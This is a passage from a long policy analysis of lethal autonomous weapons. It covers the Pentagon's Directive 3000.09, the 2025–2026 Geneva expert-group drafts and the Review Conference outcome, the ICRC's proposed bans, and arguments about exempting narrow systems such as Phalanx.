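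Critics object that the Pentagon is certifying its own weapons. Human Rights Watch and Harvard Law School's human rights clinic urged it to make the reviews transparent and to limit the waivers. Eight months later, DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023) reported that the department had given no clear answer to repeated questions about how it was carrying out the reviews. According to the Congressional Research Service, senior officials have not publicly confirmed whether the United States has developed lethal autonomous weapons.

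The Pentagon also decides which weapons go to senior review, and that can depend on how it intends to use them. Some homing missiles find their target only after launch. The directive counts them as semi-autonomous if the operators' tactics make it likely that the missile's seeker will see only the target they chose. With looser tactics, the same missile could pick its own target. In September 2026 the chair of the Geneva talks recorded that the states' working description of lethal autonomous weapons depends instead on what a system can do, according to a United Nations transcript. The group did not adopt proposals to base the description on what a system is designed for. A weapon might therefore meet the Geneva description and still not need senior review at the Pentagon.

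The Pentagon reviews its own weapons, as states generally do, and few states would show secret designs to outsiders. Congress provides some outside scrutiny. Since the defence act for 2024, the defence secretary has had to notify the congressional defence committees of any change to the directive within 30 days. Later acts added notification of every waiver and, until the end of 2029, an annual report on the approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons. These requirements make it harder to bypass the review quietly, but they inform legislators, not the public or other governments.

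### The directive's status in 2026

On 5 June 2026 President Trump ordered the military and intelligence agencies to adopt artificial intelligence faster. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) gave the Pentagon 90 days to update Directive 3000.09 and required it to review the directive every year. The memorandum requires AI systems to be reliable and controllable, defines controllability as the ability to monitor a system and take corrective action, and leaves commanders accountable. Critics doubted that these provisions would restrain anyone, and the privacy group EPIC titled its response *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026).

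The 90 days ended on 3 September. The rules described above are from the 2023 version, so any update under the June order may have changed them.

Kateryna Bondar and Matt Mande proposed that the update widen the definition of an autonomous weapon. In *Defining Autonomy*, published by the Washington think tank CSIS, they argue that officials still apply the definition mainly to drones and munitions. They want it to include software that picks targets and assigns them to other weapons, because the decision to strike may soon come from that software. Otherwise, the program that picks a simple drone's targets could go unreviewed even when the drone itself is reviewed.

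The order followed a dispute about who may set limits on military AI. In January Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told the department to require suppliers to accept "any lawful use" of their models. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, refused to allow their use for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that such weapons might be critical to national defence but that current frontier models were not reliable enough to power them. In February Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, and the company went to court. The Congressional Research Service notes that the Pentagon is not publicly known to use Claude or any similar model inside an autonomous weapon.

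Amodei's objection does not necessarily contradict the view that existing law is enough, because it is already unlawful to use a weapon that is too unreliable for anyone to direct at a military objective. The company and the Pentagon disagreed about which of them should judge a weapon's reliability.

On 10 June the Senate Armed Services Committee finished a draft of the 2027 defence bill that would put the policy's review process into law. According to Liang, the bill would make "appropriate levels of human judgment" more specific. Operators would have to be able to supervise a weapon and stop it, and the weapon would need a fail-safe that allows manual control. It would also have to keep records of the data and logic behind its choice of targets. The military would collect reports of failures and near misses in one place. No one could use autonomy or AI to decide to launch a nuclear weapon.

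The records would be an improvement, because investigators could use them to reconstruct why a weapon attacked something. But the draft gives much of the responsibility for testing to an office whose budget the Pentagon had proposed to cut by two thirds. The committee also supports autonomous weapons in general and urges the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of the technology. Under the House committee's version, the Pentagon would have to consider many of the same issues when it updates the directive, but would have more discretion.

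In the summer of 2026, Liang was unsure whether the full Congress would pass the Senate committee's provisions. Vincent (2026) reports in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* that by early December the Pentagon was setting deadlines for the planned command.

### The claim that fewer civilians would die

Governments that hold this view also argue that a ban could lead to more civilian deaths. In another 2018 paper for the Geneva talks, the United States wrote that automated functions for finding, tracking and engaging targets can make strikes more accurate and reduce the risk to civilians. Russia told other states in September 2026 that autonomous weapons could significantly reduce harm. If a weapon can correct its course until the last moment, an army may need fewer or smaller warheads to destroy a radar beside a road. An uncrewed weapon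 can also wait for a clearer view, while a frightened soldier might shoot before getting one.

However, hitting a target accurately is different from choosing the right one. A weapon that mistakes a bus for a troop carrier does more harm if its aim is good. Many of the gains in accuracy are also available from semi-autonomous weapons. To justify autonomous weapons in particular, supporters have to show that machines choose targets better than people do, or at least well enough for the other gains to outweigh their errors.

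The humanitarian case is also much stronger against a complete ban than against the mixture of prohibitions and regulations that the campaigners now propose. If autonomous weapons protect civilians only when commanders keep them to suitable targets and places, a treaty that requires those limits would preserve most of the benefit.

### Speed and jammed communications

The military argument starts with the continuous radio link that most drones need to an operator. An enemy can jam that link, and hills, distance or the curvature of the Earth can block it. Bondar and Mande write that most of these drones fall out of the sky or drift off course when they lose it. A drone that can navigate, find its target and attack without the link would still work. For this reason, according to the Congressional Research Service, people expect lethal autonomous weapons to be used mainly where communications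 are poor or blocked.

Larger drone fleets and faster combat add to the pressure for autonomy. In Ukraine, according to CSIS, hitting one target with one small drone typically takes three to six people, including a pilot, someone watching the sensors, an engineer and a commander. Drones carry out roughly 80 percent of strike missions on both sides. Bondar and Mande argue that people will not be able to process the information from much larger fleets or make decisions as fast as those fleets will require. They also see moral and economic reasons to keep soldiers away from the front. When Iran shot down an American F-15E in April 2026, the United States used 155 aircraft and hundreds of personnel to rescue the crew of two.

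Jamming is a strong reason to want autonomy, but it also removes a safeguard. If a school bus stops beside the target after launch, an operator can call off the attack only if the communications link still works. The directive lets a weapon that has reached its limits get further input from an operator, but a jammed weapon could only break off. When a military expects less communication with a weapon, its commander therefore needs to know more before activating it, and that knowledge may go out of date sooner.

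The argument from speed applies to some targets much better than others. A ship's crew has only seconds to respond to a missile close by, whatever anyone decides about autonomous weapons, but a person often has time to look at a parked truck. Sometimes the enemy's own automation creates the hurry, which gives each side a reason to automate because the other does. American officials have said they may be compelled to develop lethal autonomous weapons if competitors do. A treaty could weaken that reason, but only if each side trusted the other to keep to it. Bondar and Mande would not wait for such a treaty, since they think Russia is already learning from the autonomous systems it uses in Ukraine.

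### Russia, Turkey and the same rules read differently

On 4 September 2026 the Geneva group of government experts agreed by consensus on elements for a possible future instrument, including passages on control and human judgement. Before Turkey joined the consensus, its delegate stated for the record that these passages create no legal standards beyond existing humanitarian law and should not be read as requiring constant, direct human control in every phase of a weapon's use. Turkey also did not want the group's work ever to become a step towards a binding treaty on autonomous weapons.

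Turkey reads "must" in the text as referring only to obligations that a state already has. It is not a party to Additional Protocol I, and it declined to accept that the "must" passages reflect settled customary law. So a party to the protocol has to review a new loitering munition under Article 36, while Turkey would review the same weapon only as its own obligations require.

Russia spoke the following week, at a meeting to prepare for the Review Conference. Its delegate saw no convincing argument for additional restrictions or prohibitions, according to the transcript of the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. Russia accepts that human control is important for complying with the law, but says that states should decide for themselves what forms it takes. Both governments object to other states defining human involvement for them, but neither rejects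 it outright.

Austria warned at the same meeting against a "myriad of national approaches and interpretations", which it said could undermine international law. The worry is reasonable, because one state could require an operator to watch every strike while another only required an operator to approve the mission the day before, and both could say that they exercise human control. If a weapon then struck a market, lawyers could still ask whether the attack was indiscriminate or disproportionate, but they would have no shared standard for deciding whether it had involved enough human judgement.

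Supporters of the existing law can reply that states would also disagree about how to interpret a new treaty, and that a strict one might not bind the countries that build the most weapons, which could refuse to join. The United States proposed that states voluntarily tell one another how they apply the law to these weapons, and India asked for a similar exchange. If Russia and Turkey took part, other governments could at least find out what each means by human control, though they would still have no agreed way to say that a state's version was inadequate.

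## The view that the context decides how much human judgement is needed

Many governments, including Austria, favour common rules for autonomous weapons but not the same rule for every weapon. Austria did not want every state to invent its own version of human control. These governments think people must always exercise judgement over an autonomous weapon, but that the target and the surroundings determine how much judgement is enough and when people must exercise it. A ship's crew facing missiles on the open sea could make all its judgements when it activates the weapon, while an officer who sends a drone over an inhabited district might have to approve the strike personally.

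Many of these governments want a treaty with two tiers. The first would prohibit weapons that no context could make acceptable. The second would let armed forces use all other autonomous weapons within limits that suit the context. In the last week of the Geneva talks, Switzerland described the idea as "clear prohibitions of certain systems and effective regulations of others", according to a machine-generated transcript (United Nations, *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies*, 2026).

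Governments can agree on two tiers and still disagree about which weapons the first should ban. A modest version bans only weapons that are already illegal, such as those that nobody can direct at a military objective. Sceptics can accept this easily because it changes little. The Red Cross wants a more ambitious version that also bans weapons no treaty now prohibits by name.

### The Red Cross proposal

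In its *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (August 2026), the ICRC asks states to ban the development and use of autonomous weapons that are "triggered by the presence, proximity or contact of one or more persons", or whose target profile otherwise represents people. The wording closely follows the definition of an anti-personnel mine in the 1997 treaty that bans those mines. A weapon that targets tanks would remain lawful even though tanks have crews, because its target profile describes a vehicle.

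The main reason is the risk of unlawful killing. The ICRC finds it difficult to envisage realistic combat in which a weapon aimed at people would not pose a significant risk of this, both to civilians and to soldiers who are wounded, sick or surrendering. The risk remains even where no civilian goes, such as a strip of ground between two trench lines, because a heat sensor may not distinguish an attacker from a wounded soldier crawling back or one who has come forward to surrender. The argument would weaken if machines became good at recognising who is out of the fight, which is why people who reject killing by machine on principle do not rely on it.

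The ICRC also warns that such weapons could spread to police and security forces, which human rights law allows to use force only as a last resort. The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons governs armed conflict, so a ban on use alone would not apply to the police. This is presumably a good reason to ban development as well, since a state that never builds the weapons would have none to give its police. The paper adds that armed groups, criminals and terrorists could acquire or modify these weapons. The same is true of most small weapons, and a treaty would not bind criminals, though it might reduce the number of manufacturers they could buy from.

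The ICRC's second request is to limit the remaining weapons to targets that are military objectives by nature, because other objects can become civilian again between activation and strike. A bus carrying soldiers at activation might be carrying civilians when the weapon hits it, but a tank is much less likely to change status in that time.

This restriction would help with distinction but hardly at all with proportionality, because a tank beside a hospital would still be a permitted target. It would also exclude targets such as requisitioned trucks and houses that the enemy uses as command posts. Armies might object that such targets are much of what they need to hit, but they could still attack them with any weapon for which a person picks the individual truck or house.

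### The December 2025 draft

The Geneva group had a mandate from 2023 to formulate, by consensus, "a set of elements of an instrument" without deciding whether the instrument would be a treaty. It met for 30 days over three years. Its chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, kept a "rolling text", a draft that he revised as the talks went on. By 2025 the draft's central phrase was "context-appropriate human judgement and control".

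Delegations were not sure what this phrase meant. *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 3*, from Reaching Critical Will, a disarmament group that follows the talks, reproduces questions that the chair put to them. The chair asked whether the phrase acknowledged that people could sometimes exercise judgement indirectly, for instance before the system selects a target, and which factors should decide the amount and timing of that judgement. These are the right questions, but states disagree about the answers. Delegates were still debating the phrase that September, when 42 states said they were ready to move towards negotiations based on the draft, according to Reaching Critical Will's *Group of Governmental Experts on autonomous weapons digs into details of elements* (2025).

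The fullest version is the *Rolling text* (2025) of the GGE on LAWS, the group's draft of 18 December. (LAWS stands for lethal autonomous weapons systems.) It prohibits the use of these weapons if nobody can anticipate and limit their effects as the law requires in the circumstances. For the rest, it makes context-appropriate human judgement and control a condition of lawful use and lists measures by which states should ensure it:

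- The weapon operates under a responsible chain of command, in which a human assesses the legal obligations and gives due regard to ethics.
- The people responsible can adequately anticipate and control its effects. To make that possible, they limit the types of target, the duration, the area and the number of engagements.
- The weapon cannot significantly change its own mission parameters without human intervention, including by learning during the mission.
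- People can deactivate it in time, or it can destroy or disable itself.
- It operates only within a defined perimeter and only against "military objects".

An officer could check a plan against most of this list, but not against the phrase "context-appropriate" alone. Some items are still too loose. A jammed drone that self-destructs when its fuel runs low would satisfy the fourth measure, even if nobody could have called it off. The last measure is ambiguous because "military objects" is not the usual legal term. The ICRC reads it as meaning only military objectives by nature, but it could also be read to include a requisitioned truck, which is a lawful target while soldiers are using it.

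The draft also had a paragraph against making, stockpiling or transferring autonomous weapons that nobody could use lawfully, though it let states keep a minimum number for training and developing countermeasures. Every part of the draft was provisional until all of it was agreed.

### What survived in September 2026

On 7 July 2026 the chair circulated a new draft in the form of a final report. It was stricter than the December draft in one respect, because it required the weapons to be predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable, words the earlier draft had not used. A system is generally called traceable if people can reconstruct how it came to act, and explainable if they can say why in terms a person can follow. But the new draft dropped the restriction to military objects. The ICRC regretted this but still urged states to adopt the new draft as a "strong and sufficient basis" for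 negotiating a treaty in 2027.

| Provision | December 2025 draft | July 2026 draft | Text adopted on 4 September 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human judgement | Yes, as "context-appropriate human judgement and control" | Yes, together with control | Yes, as "control and human judgment" |
| Use only against military objects | Yes | No | No |
| Ban on weapons that target people | No | No | No |
| Duty not to make or transfer unlawful weapons | Yes | Yes | No |
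| Predictability, reliability, traceability | Not by name | Yes | No |
| Explainability | Not by name | Yes | No |

The cuts came in two steps. On the morning of 3 September the chair presented a revision without the paragraph on making and transferring unlawful weapons. According to the United Nations transcript, he explained that some delegations would not accept "shall" because it sounded like a treaty, and that "should" might have weakened duties states already have. Several delegations regretted the loss that afternoon. United Nations records of the session show that Chile also noted that explainability was no longer listed alongside predictability, reliability and traceability. Norway called the compromise a "razor-thin landing zone" and warned that it could hardly accept anything weaker.

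The remaining three words disappeared on the last day. 谭 (2026), in *美俄被曝在联合国管控AI武器谈判中弱化安全条款*, an article for the Chinese news agency Xinhua, relays the Washington Post's account, which is based on documents and three people with knowledge of the talks. American and Russian diplomats pushed through extensive changes with the cameras off and civil society observers out of the room. Each side had about ten lawyers working on the text, and smaller delegations could not keep up. The group adopted the result by consensus in the early hours of 5 September, after stopping the clock so that the report could be dated the 4th.

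Human Rights Watch's *UN talks on killer robots ends with calls for negotiations growing* (2026) reports that the final text no longer mentions predictability, reliability, explainability, traceability, ethics, or the design and development of weapons. The text also now covers only international humanitarian law, while earlier versions covered international law in general. This excludes human rights law, including the rules that the ICRC invokes against police use of autonomous weapons.

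According to the Washington Post, the two countries also removed a requirement for humans to review targets selected by AI before a strike. IANS's *US, Russia weaken UN killer-AI safeguards* (2026) lists this removal first in its summary. Such a requirement is hard to take literally, though its removal sounds like the most serious cut. If a person had to review every target before every strike, no weapon could lawfully operate autonomously, and the rest of the text would have had little to regulate. The closest clause in the December draft was milder. It called for a human to assess legal obligations with regard to the effects of the weapon's targeting functions, which an officer could arguably do once, at activation.

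The remaining text on human judgement is still a gain for people who want such judgement required by law. States agreed that control and human judgement are needed to comply with the law of armed conflict, and the text specifies how people exercise them. The measure on mission parameters seems to have stayed in the text, because Turkey stated for the record that the measure does not stop a weapon from acting alone within parameters a human has already authorised.

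The new word order, "control and human judgment", may also matter because "human" describes only "judgment". During the talks, Human Rights Watch's *Convention on Conventional Weapons Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) strongly recommended linking "human" to both words. Under the new wording, a government could argue that software which keeps a weapon inside its search area provides the control, so people need to provide only the judgement.

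The text's requirement on predictability is now weaker. The December draft required states to ensure that commanders and operators understood what a weapon could do and what effects to expect. The chair changed this on 3 September because, he said, it is difficult to ensure that someone understands. States must now ensure that the use and anticipated effects of a weapon *can* be understood. A state that provided a manual its operators never read might meet the new standard, but it would not have met the old one.

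This does not mean that the United States wants unpredictable weapons. Xinhua points out that the Pentagon's 2023 directive has several provisions similar to the deleted ones. Some delegations objected that the terms were not agreed terms of humanitarian law and had no shared meaning. United Nations records show that the chair had tried to address the complaint about ambiguity by deleting the word "adequate", and that in the same revision he required a weapon's effects, as well as its operation, to be predictable. These changes made the clause clearer but also stricter, which probably did not help win over its opponents.

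Existing law makes up for part of the loss. It prohibits indiscriminate attacks, so a commander who has no idea what a weapon will hit may not launch it, whether or not the Geneva text contains the word "predictable". But it does not support explainability in the same way, because no rule on attack expressly requires that anyone be able to follow how a weapon gets from its sensor readings to its choice of target. A weapon that behaves well in every test but works in a way its makers cannot explain would therefore pass under the agreed text, though it might have failed under the July draft.

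### Sari's criticism of the definition

The measures apply only to weapons that meet the group's definition, in paragraph 25 of the report. Aurel Sari examines this definition in *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026), on the blog EJIL: Talk!. Under the agreed wording, such a system consists of at least one weapon and technological components "operating together", and it can find, choose and attack a target, with deadly results, without its human operator intervening.

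Earlier drafts required the components to be "functionally integrated". Sari gives the example of a military weather station that sends data to a missile battery. Under the old wording, the station was not part of the weapon, because the battery can fire without the data. Its status is less clear under the new wording, because the two do operate together. The chair told delegates that the new phrase means the same as the old one and only avoids terms they might understand differently, but Sari doubts this.

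The problem grows when armies connect many sensors and weapons in a network. A drone might spot a launcher, a program on a server might confirm what it is, and a battery elsewhere might fire. An hour later, another drone and another battery might do the same jobs, so nobody could say in advance which pieces of equipment make up the autonomous weapon. Sari argues that the definition depends on what a system can do, so a sensor might fall under it merely because it could feed into such an attack. States party to Additional Protocol I might then have to put the sensor through a legal review as if it were a weapon. He does not think a wide definition is necessarily a flaw, but he cannot tell whether states intended this one to be so wide.

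 A state cannot escape a wide definition by dividing a weapon into parts and calling each part something else.

The definition raises fewer doubts about self-contained weapons. A ship's gun that shoots only at missiles seems to meet it, because the gun can kill the crew of an aircraft and its intended purpose makes no difference. The December draft had mentioned the "possible exclusion of certain types of systems" at a later stage, but named none.

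The chair recorded that a weapon is not choosing in the relevant sense if the personnel themselves have picked out the specific group it attacks, such as one formation of vehicles. Under this reading, the system is autonomous if they name only a class and it determines which members to attack. The Pentagon draws nearly the same distinction. The chair's reading partly answers Sari, who has argued that a definition should depend less on the words connecting identifying, selecting and engaging a target, and more on how operator and system divide the work. But the chair gave this reading aloud, hours before the adoption, and a government that dislikes it could dispute it in later negotiations.

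### The Review Conference of November 2026

The Seventh Review Conference had to decide what to do with the agreed elements. The convention has 128 parties and takes decisions by consensus, so any party can block a proposal. Support for a treaty had grown quickly. In early September, Human Rights Watch counted 76 states in favour of negotiations, including 70 parties to the convention, a majority of the 128. By the middle of the conference, Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that supported a binding instrument or were open to negotiating one, according to Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026).

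Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama led the push for a binding protocol. The United States preferred voluntary norms. Russia held that existing law already covers these weapons, and it raised procedural objections.

In *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (2026), Magnus Løvold, who writes a newsletter on the laws of war, reports that the week's main proposal was to negotiate a legally binding protocol by 2028. By Friday afternoon this had become a "framework protocol", which nobody seemed able to explain. Later versions replaced the protocol with an "instrument" that would have binding and non-binding elements. At about two in the morning on the final night, the text still had the words "negotiate" and "prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both, and they were gone by half past three.

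On 21 November the conference gave the expert group a mandate to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" in 2027 and 2028. States will decide only after the drafting whether the instrument will be a binding protocol or a non-binding framework.

The Swiss government, whose ambassador presided, called the outcome a significant step forward. Ziegler (2026), in *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus*, presents this judgement alongside a much less enthusiastic press report. The Swiss view has some merit, since the group now has to draft an instrument rather than just elements of one. The Red Cross regretted the lack of a clear mandate to negotiate binding rules. Løvold thinks the outcome gives Russia and the United States a veto over any binding rules under the convention, and that serious states will have to go elsewhere.

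Governments could agree a treaty outside the convention, as they did for anti-personnel mines and cluster munitions after talks within it had disappointed them. Neither the United States nor Russia joined either of those treaties. A treaty on autonomous weapons made this way could have a strong first tier, including the ban on targeting people, but it would probably not bind some of the states most likely to build the weapons.

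### Four cases

Whether "context-appropriate" settles anything is easier to see from cases than from the phrase.

Every version of the text leads to the same conclusion about a ship's gun that shoots at missiles on the open sea, but almost everyone in the debate already agreed about this gun. The crew exercises its judgement when it switches the gun to automatic, and hardly anybody is nearby to harm.

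Suppose an officer wants to send a radar-hunting drone over a valley for two hours, and a village there has an air-defence radar beside its school. A radar of this kind is a military objective by nature, so the restriction the Red Cross wants would not stop the attack. The December draft would have the officer limit the area and the time, but it does not indicate whether two hours is too long or whether the search area may include the village. The officer still has to work that out from the rule of proportionality.

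The third case is a drone that looks for trucks near a town, and here the drafts do differ. If "military objects" means objects that are military in themselves, the December draft rules out an attack on ordinary trucks that the enemy has requisitioned. The adopted text has no such limit. Two governments could cite the same paragraph for different conclusions, one that the context requires a person to confirm each truck, and the other that a good intelligence report from that morning is enough.

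The Red Cross would ban an autonomous weapon that attacks infantry between two trench lines. No version of the Geneva text from December onwards would ban it, so each state is left to judge whether it can use the weapon lawfully.

The specific limits settle cases that the word "context" mostly leaves open. States could agree on the general phrase because each was free to interpret it, and they found the specific limits harder to accept because those left them less freedom. The restriction on targets, which was removed before the final week began, would have decided the case of the trucks.

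Supporters of a flexible standard can fairly answer that nobody could write a table of permitted hours and distances for every location. Proportionality is vague too, and armies have applied it for decades. Britain argued similarly at the talks, and expected lawyers and engineers to work out the principles in other settings. But a vague standard becomes clearer only if people can examine earlier cases and argue about whether the judgement was good enough. For an autonomous weapon, investigators would need to know what the officer knew at activation and what the weapon detected before it struck. The traceability clause would have helped them find out what the weapon detected. The expert group can restore the clause in 2027 if neither the United States nor Russia objects.

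## The proposal to exempt narrow, fully understood systems

Almost everyone in the debate accepts a ship's gun that shoots at missiles over the open sea. People who would exempt narrow systems try to explain what makes this gun acceptable, so that they can apply the same explanation to other weapons. Governments and scholars have supplied different parts of the argument, which runs roughly as follows:

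1. People must judge attacks because circumstances vary in ways that nobody can fully write into rules beforehand.
2. In a tightly bounded domain, circumstances vary so little that people can work through the possibilities before they activate the weapon.
3. A simple, interpretable weapon does only what they have worked through.
4. So the judgement that people exercised at design and activation covers every engagement.

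A crew in mid-ocean can follow these steps for Phalanx. Only a few kinds of object are likely to fly at the ship, such as an enemy missile, an enemy aircraft, a friendly jet or the ship's own helicopter. The crew can decide beforehand which of these the gun should shoot at and check that its settings produce that result. Nobody could do the same for a road outside a town, where a truck may be carrying shells or a family fleeing the fighting.

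The work can go wrong even at sea. In *Bounded Autonomy*, a chapter on military uses of AI, Schraagen notes that Phalanx and a similar gun called Goalkeeper date from the 1970s and use no AI. Operators set upper and lower limits for features such as speed and angle of approach, and the gun attacks whatever falls between them, including friendly targets. A gun that shoots down a friendly jet in this way has worked as designed, and the mistake lies with the people who chose limits that a friendly jet could meet. An interpretable design makes it easier for people to find such a mistake in advance, but they still have to check for it.

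Circumstances can also change after people have considered them. Tan imagines a brigade that launches a swarm of drones at a formation of enemy tanks that aircraft spotted 20 minutes earlier. By the time the drones arrive, the tanks have scattered for cover. The Pentagon's definitions leave it unclear whether the drones may now search for the tanks one by one. Under the exemption argument they may not, because the brigade considered a formation in one place, not single tanks that may be hiding in farmyards.

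The argument also assumes that varying circumstances are the only reason people must judge attacks. It does not address Heyns's objection about dignity, which applies even to a weapon that kills soldiers in an empty desert.

### What "exempt" can mean

Under a full exemption, no rule on human judgement would apply to the ship's gun, although the ordinary rules on attack still would. Under a lighter duty, the rule would apply but might require only that a sailor watch the display and be able to stop the gun. Someone could also argue that people meet the whole duty in advance, when engineers design the gun and an officer decides to switch it to automatic in these waters.

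Suppose the ship leaves the open sea for a strait with an airport beside it, and the gun shoots down a small passenger plane. Under a lighter duty, investigators will ask whether the sailor was watching. If people must meet the duty in advance, investigators will ask what the captain considered before leaving the gun on automatic near an airport, which seems the more important question. Under a full exemption, they could ask whether the attack broke the ordinary rules, but the captain would have had no separate duty to consider the airport.

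The four steps support only the claim that people can meet the duty in advance. They rely on earlier judgement to cover each engagement, so somebody must have exercised that judgement. A full exemption would need the further premise that some weapons are so safe that nobody has to think about where to use them. The passenger plane example shows that even Phalanx is not that safe.

### Leaving simple weapons out of the rules

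Some governments come close to a full exemption by leaving simple weapons out of the definition. Seven European states, including Germany, Italy and Norway, outlined a possible instrument in an annex to France's *Resolution 78/241 « Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems »* (2024), a submission to the UN Secretary-General. The instrument would exclude remotely piloted weapons, "automated systems" and systems that are autonomous only in minor functions such as holding altitude.

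The exclusion clause gives no test for telling an automated weapon from an autonomous one. Phalanx is automated in the everyday sense, but it also meets the annex's definition of an autonomous weapon, which is much the same as the Pentagon's. If any weapon that follows fixed rules counted as automated, a drone with a fixed rule to attack anything shaped like a truck would escape every limit in the instrument, even in places where that rule would be very dangerous.

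Under the December 2025 draft of the GGE on LAWS, by contrast, a system still meets the definition when people have set its target parameters. This seems better, because people set the parameters of almost every weapon.

France and Germany's *Outline for a normative and operational framework on emerging technologies* (2021) also distinguishes weapons by who sets the mission. States would commit never to develop or use "fully autonomous" weapons that operate completely outside human command. They could use other autonomous weapons if people define the objective, the types of target and the limits in time and space. Commanders and operators would have to understand such a weapon well enough to predict its behaviour and explain it afterwards, and a person would have to approve any substantial change to the mission.

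France later called the permitted weapons "partially" autonomous. The annex describes the forbidden ones as able to set their own objectives, or to change their programme or mission without human validation.

Hardly any existing weapon would be forbidden. The Harpy and a drone that looks for trucks would both count as partially autonomous, although only the Harpy has an easily recognised target. Schraagen thinks responsible commanders would refuse a weapon that governs itself, because they could not predict what it would do. Armies would therefore lose little by giving such weapons up. Most of the protection would have to come from the limits on each mission, which the two governments allow to vary with the situation.

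Schraagen offers a theory that would justify this approach. The term "bounded autonomy" refers to the economist Herbert Simon's "bounded rationality", the idea that people reason within simplified models of a world too complex for them. Schraagen argues that weapons likewise operate on their own only within bounds that people have set, often through months of design, testing and planning by hundreds of people. On this view, a loitering munition is not fundamentally different from a guided missile, because people programmed the target parameters of both.

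This argument is right about how much people do before a strike, but by its standard nearly every weapon would be under human control, whether narrow or not. An engineer who wrote a target profile for tanks five years ago exercised judgement about tanks in general, without considering the tank now parked beside a hospital. Human judgement covers an engagement only if somebody has considered its circumstances, at least as one possibility.

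### The exceptions in Directive 3000.09

The Pentagon's exceptions are a lighter duty, and only a procedural one. According to the text that Scharre reproduces, four groups of weapons do not need senior review:

- semi-autonomous weapons that have no autonomous mode;
- weapons that attack objects, under an operator's supervision, to defend a crewed base, vehicle or ship from sudden or massed attacks;
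- weapons that attack objects, under an operator's supervision, to defend uncrewed vehicles and vessels on operations;
- weapons that use only non-lethal, non-kinetic force against objects, as a jammer might.

The general requirements still apply to these weapons, including testing and appropriate human judgement.

The exceptions depend mainly on what the weapon attacks, what it defends and whether somebody supervises it, and none requires a simple design. A gun that ran on a neural network could skip senior review on the same terms as Phalanx. Under a general clause in the directive, the relevant staff should be able to audit and explain the technology, but that clause applies to weapons whether or not they go through senior review. The word "objects" also covers more than missiles, including speedboats with people aboard.

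The 2023 revision widened the exceptions. Under the 2012 text, a supervised weapon had to be in the same place as people who could shut it down by hand if it malfunctioned. Scharre points out that the revision dropped this condition. Unlike the exception for crewed ships, the exception for defending uncrewed vessels does not require the attack to be sudden or massed.

So a gun on an uncrewed boat in a crowded strait could go without senior review, even though its supervisor might be far away and dependent on a radio link. This is hard to justify by analogy with Phalanx. A warship's crew lets its gun fire automatically because they may die within seconds if it doesn't. If an uncrewed boat holds fire while someone checks, its owner usually risks only the boat.

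### Amoroso and Tamburrini's scale

*What Makes Human Control over Weapon Systems “Meaningful”?*, by Daniele Amoroso and Guglielmo Tamburrini of the universities of Cagliari and Naples, gives the most careful version of this proposal. They start from what human control is for. It should stop a malfunction from harming civilians, leave someone who can answer for a violation, and ensure that a moral agent makes the decisions that affect people's lives. They think no single level of control achieves this for every weapon, so they set out five levels.

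| Level | What the program does | What the person does | When it is allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Nothing in choosing targets | Chooses the target and starts the attack | Always |
| 2 | Suggests targets | Chooses among them | Always |
| 3 | Chooses the target | Must approve before the attack | For targets known and mapped beforehand, or in places without civilians |
| 4 | Chooses and attacks | Supervises and can stop the attack | For defending occupied sites and vehicles |
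| 5 | Chooses and attacks | Nothing after activation | Never |

Levels 1 and 2 are the default. Any lower level of human control needs an exception that states have agreed internationally, written as a rule with conditions on what the weapon does, where it operates and how it works. For example, a rule might allow a weapon to operate under a supervisor with a veto if it only defends an occupied base against incoming shells. The ability to loiter, learn or move in a swarm makes a weapon less predictable, so each is a strong reason to require level 1 or 2.

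Only levels 4 and 5 describe autonomous weapons, because at the other levels a person chooses or approves each target. The only autonomous weapons the scheme accepts are therefore supervised defences such as Phalanx, Israel's Iron Dome and Germany's MANTIS. The Harpy could no longer operate as designed, because a person would have to choose its target. Amoroso and Tamburrini want a person to approve each attack on human or crewed targets even where there are no civilians, such as on the high seas or in a desert, to check whether anyone there has surrendered or can no longer fight.

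The supervisor's veto is the weakest part of the case for Phalanx. Amoroso and Tamburrini require weapons to give operators understandable information and reasons for what the machine is about to do. They admit in a note that split-second defences may be too fast for this, and suggest a special display, such as one using colours to show how closely an incoming object resembles a known projectile. A sailor who sees such a display for a few seconds can make only a very quick judgement. If the gun is acceptable, it must then be mostly because of what people decided earlier, including where to switch it on. Yet the ban on level 5 implies that earlier decisions can never be enough by themselves. In a later version of the scheme, they left room for level 5 only if space and time are so restricted that each targeting decision can reliably be traced to people.

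The proposal differs most from Pentagon policy in who decides on exceptions. The Pentagon exempts its own weapons from its own review, but under the proposal a navy could not use a lower level of control until other states agreed to it. This puts the burden of proof on the user, who knows the most about the weapon. Military powers would also have a reason to bargain, because they would want exceptions for guns they already own. But they would first have to accept the strict default, and Russia sees no need for any new restrictions.

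### A test on the anti-personnel mine

The anti-personnel mine is a good test of the exemption argument because it is even simpler than Phalanx. A typical mine explodes when something presses on a plate with more than a few kilograms of force, a mechanism anyone can understand. It has one task, stays where a soldier put it, and cannot learn or change its mission. If these properties were enough, the mine would have one of the strongest claims to an exemption. Yet more than 150 states have banned it under the 1997 treaty, although Al-Monitor (2026) reports that some European countries have recently withdrawn over Russian threats.

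Mines are a fair test of the argument even though Sari and the Pentagon both exclude them from autonomous weapons, because the argument doesn't depend on whether a weapon selects its targets. It requires only a bounded domain and a design whose behaviour people have worked through. If a mine can meet both conditions and still be unacceptable, the argument is missing something.

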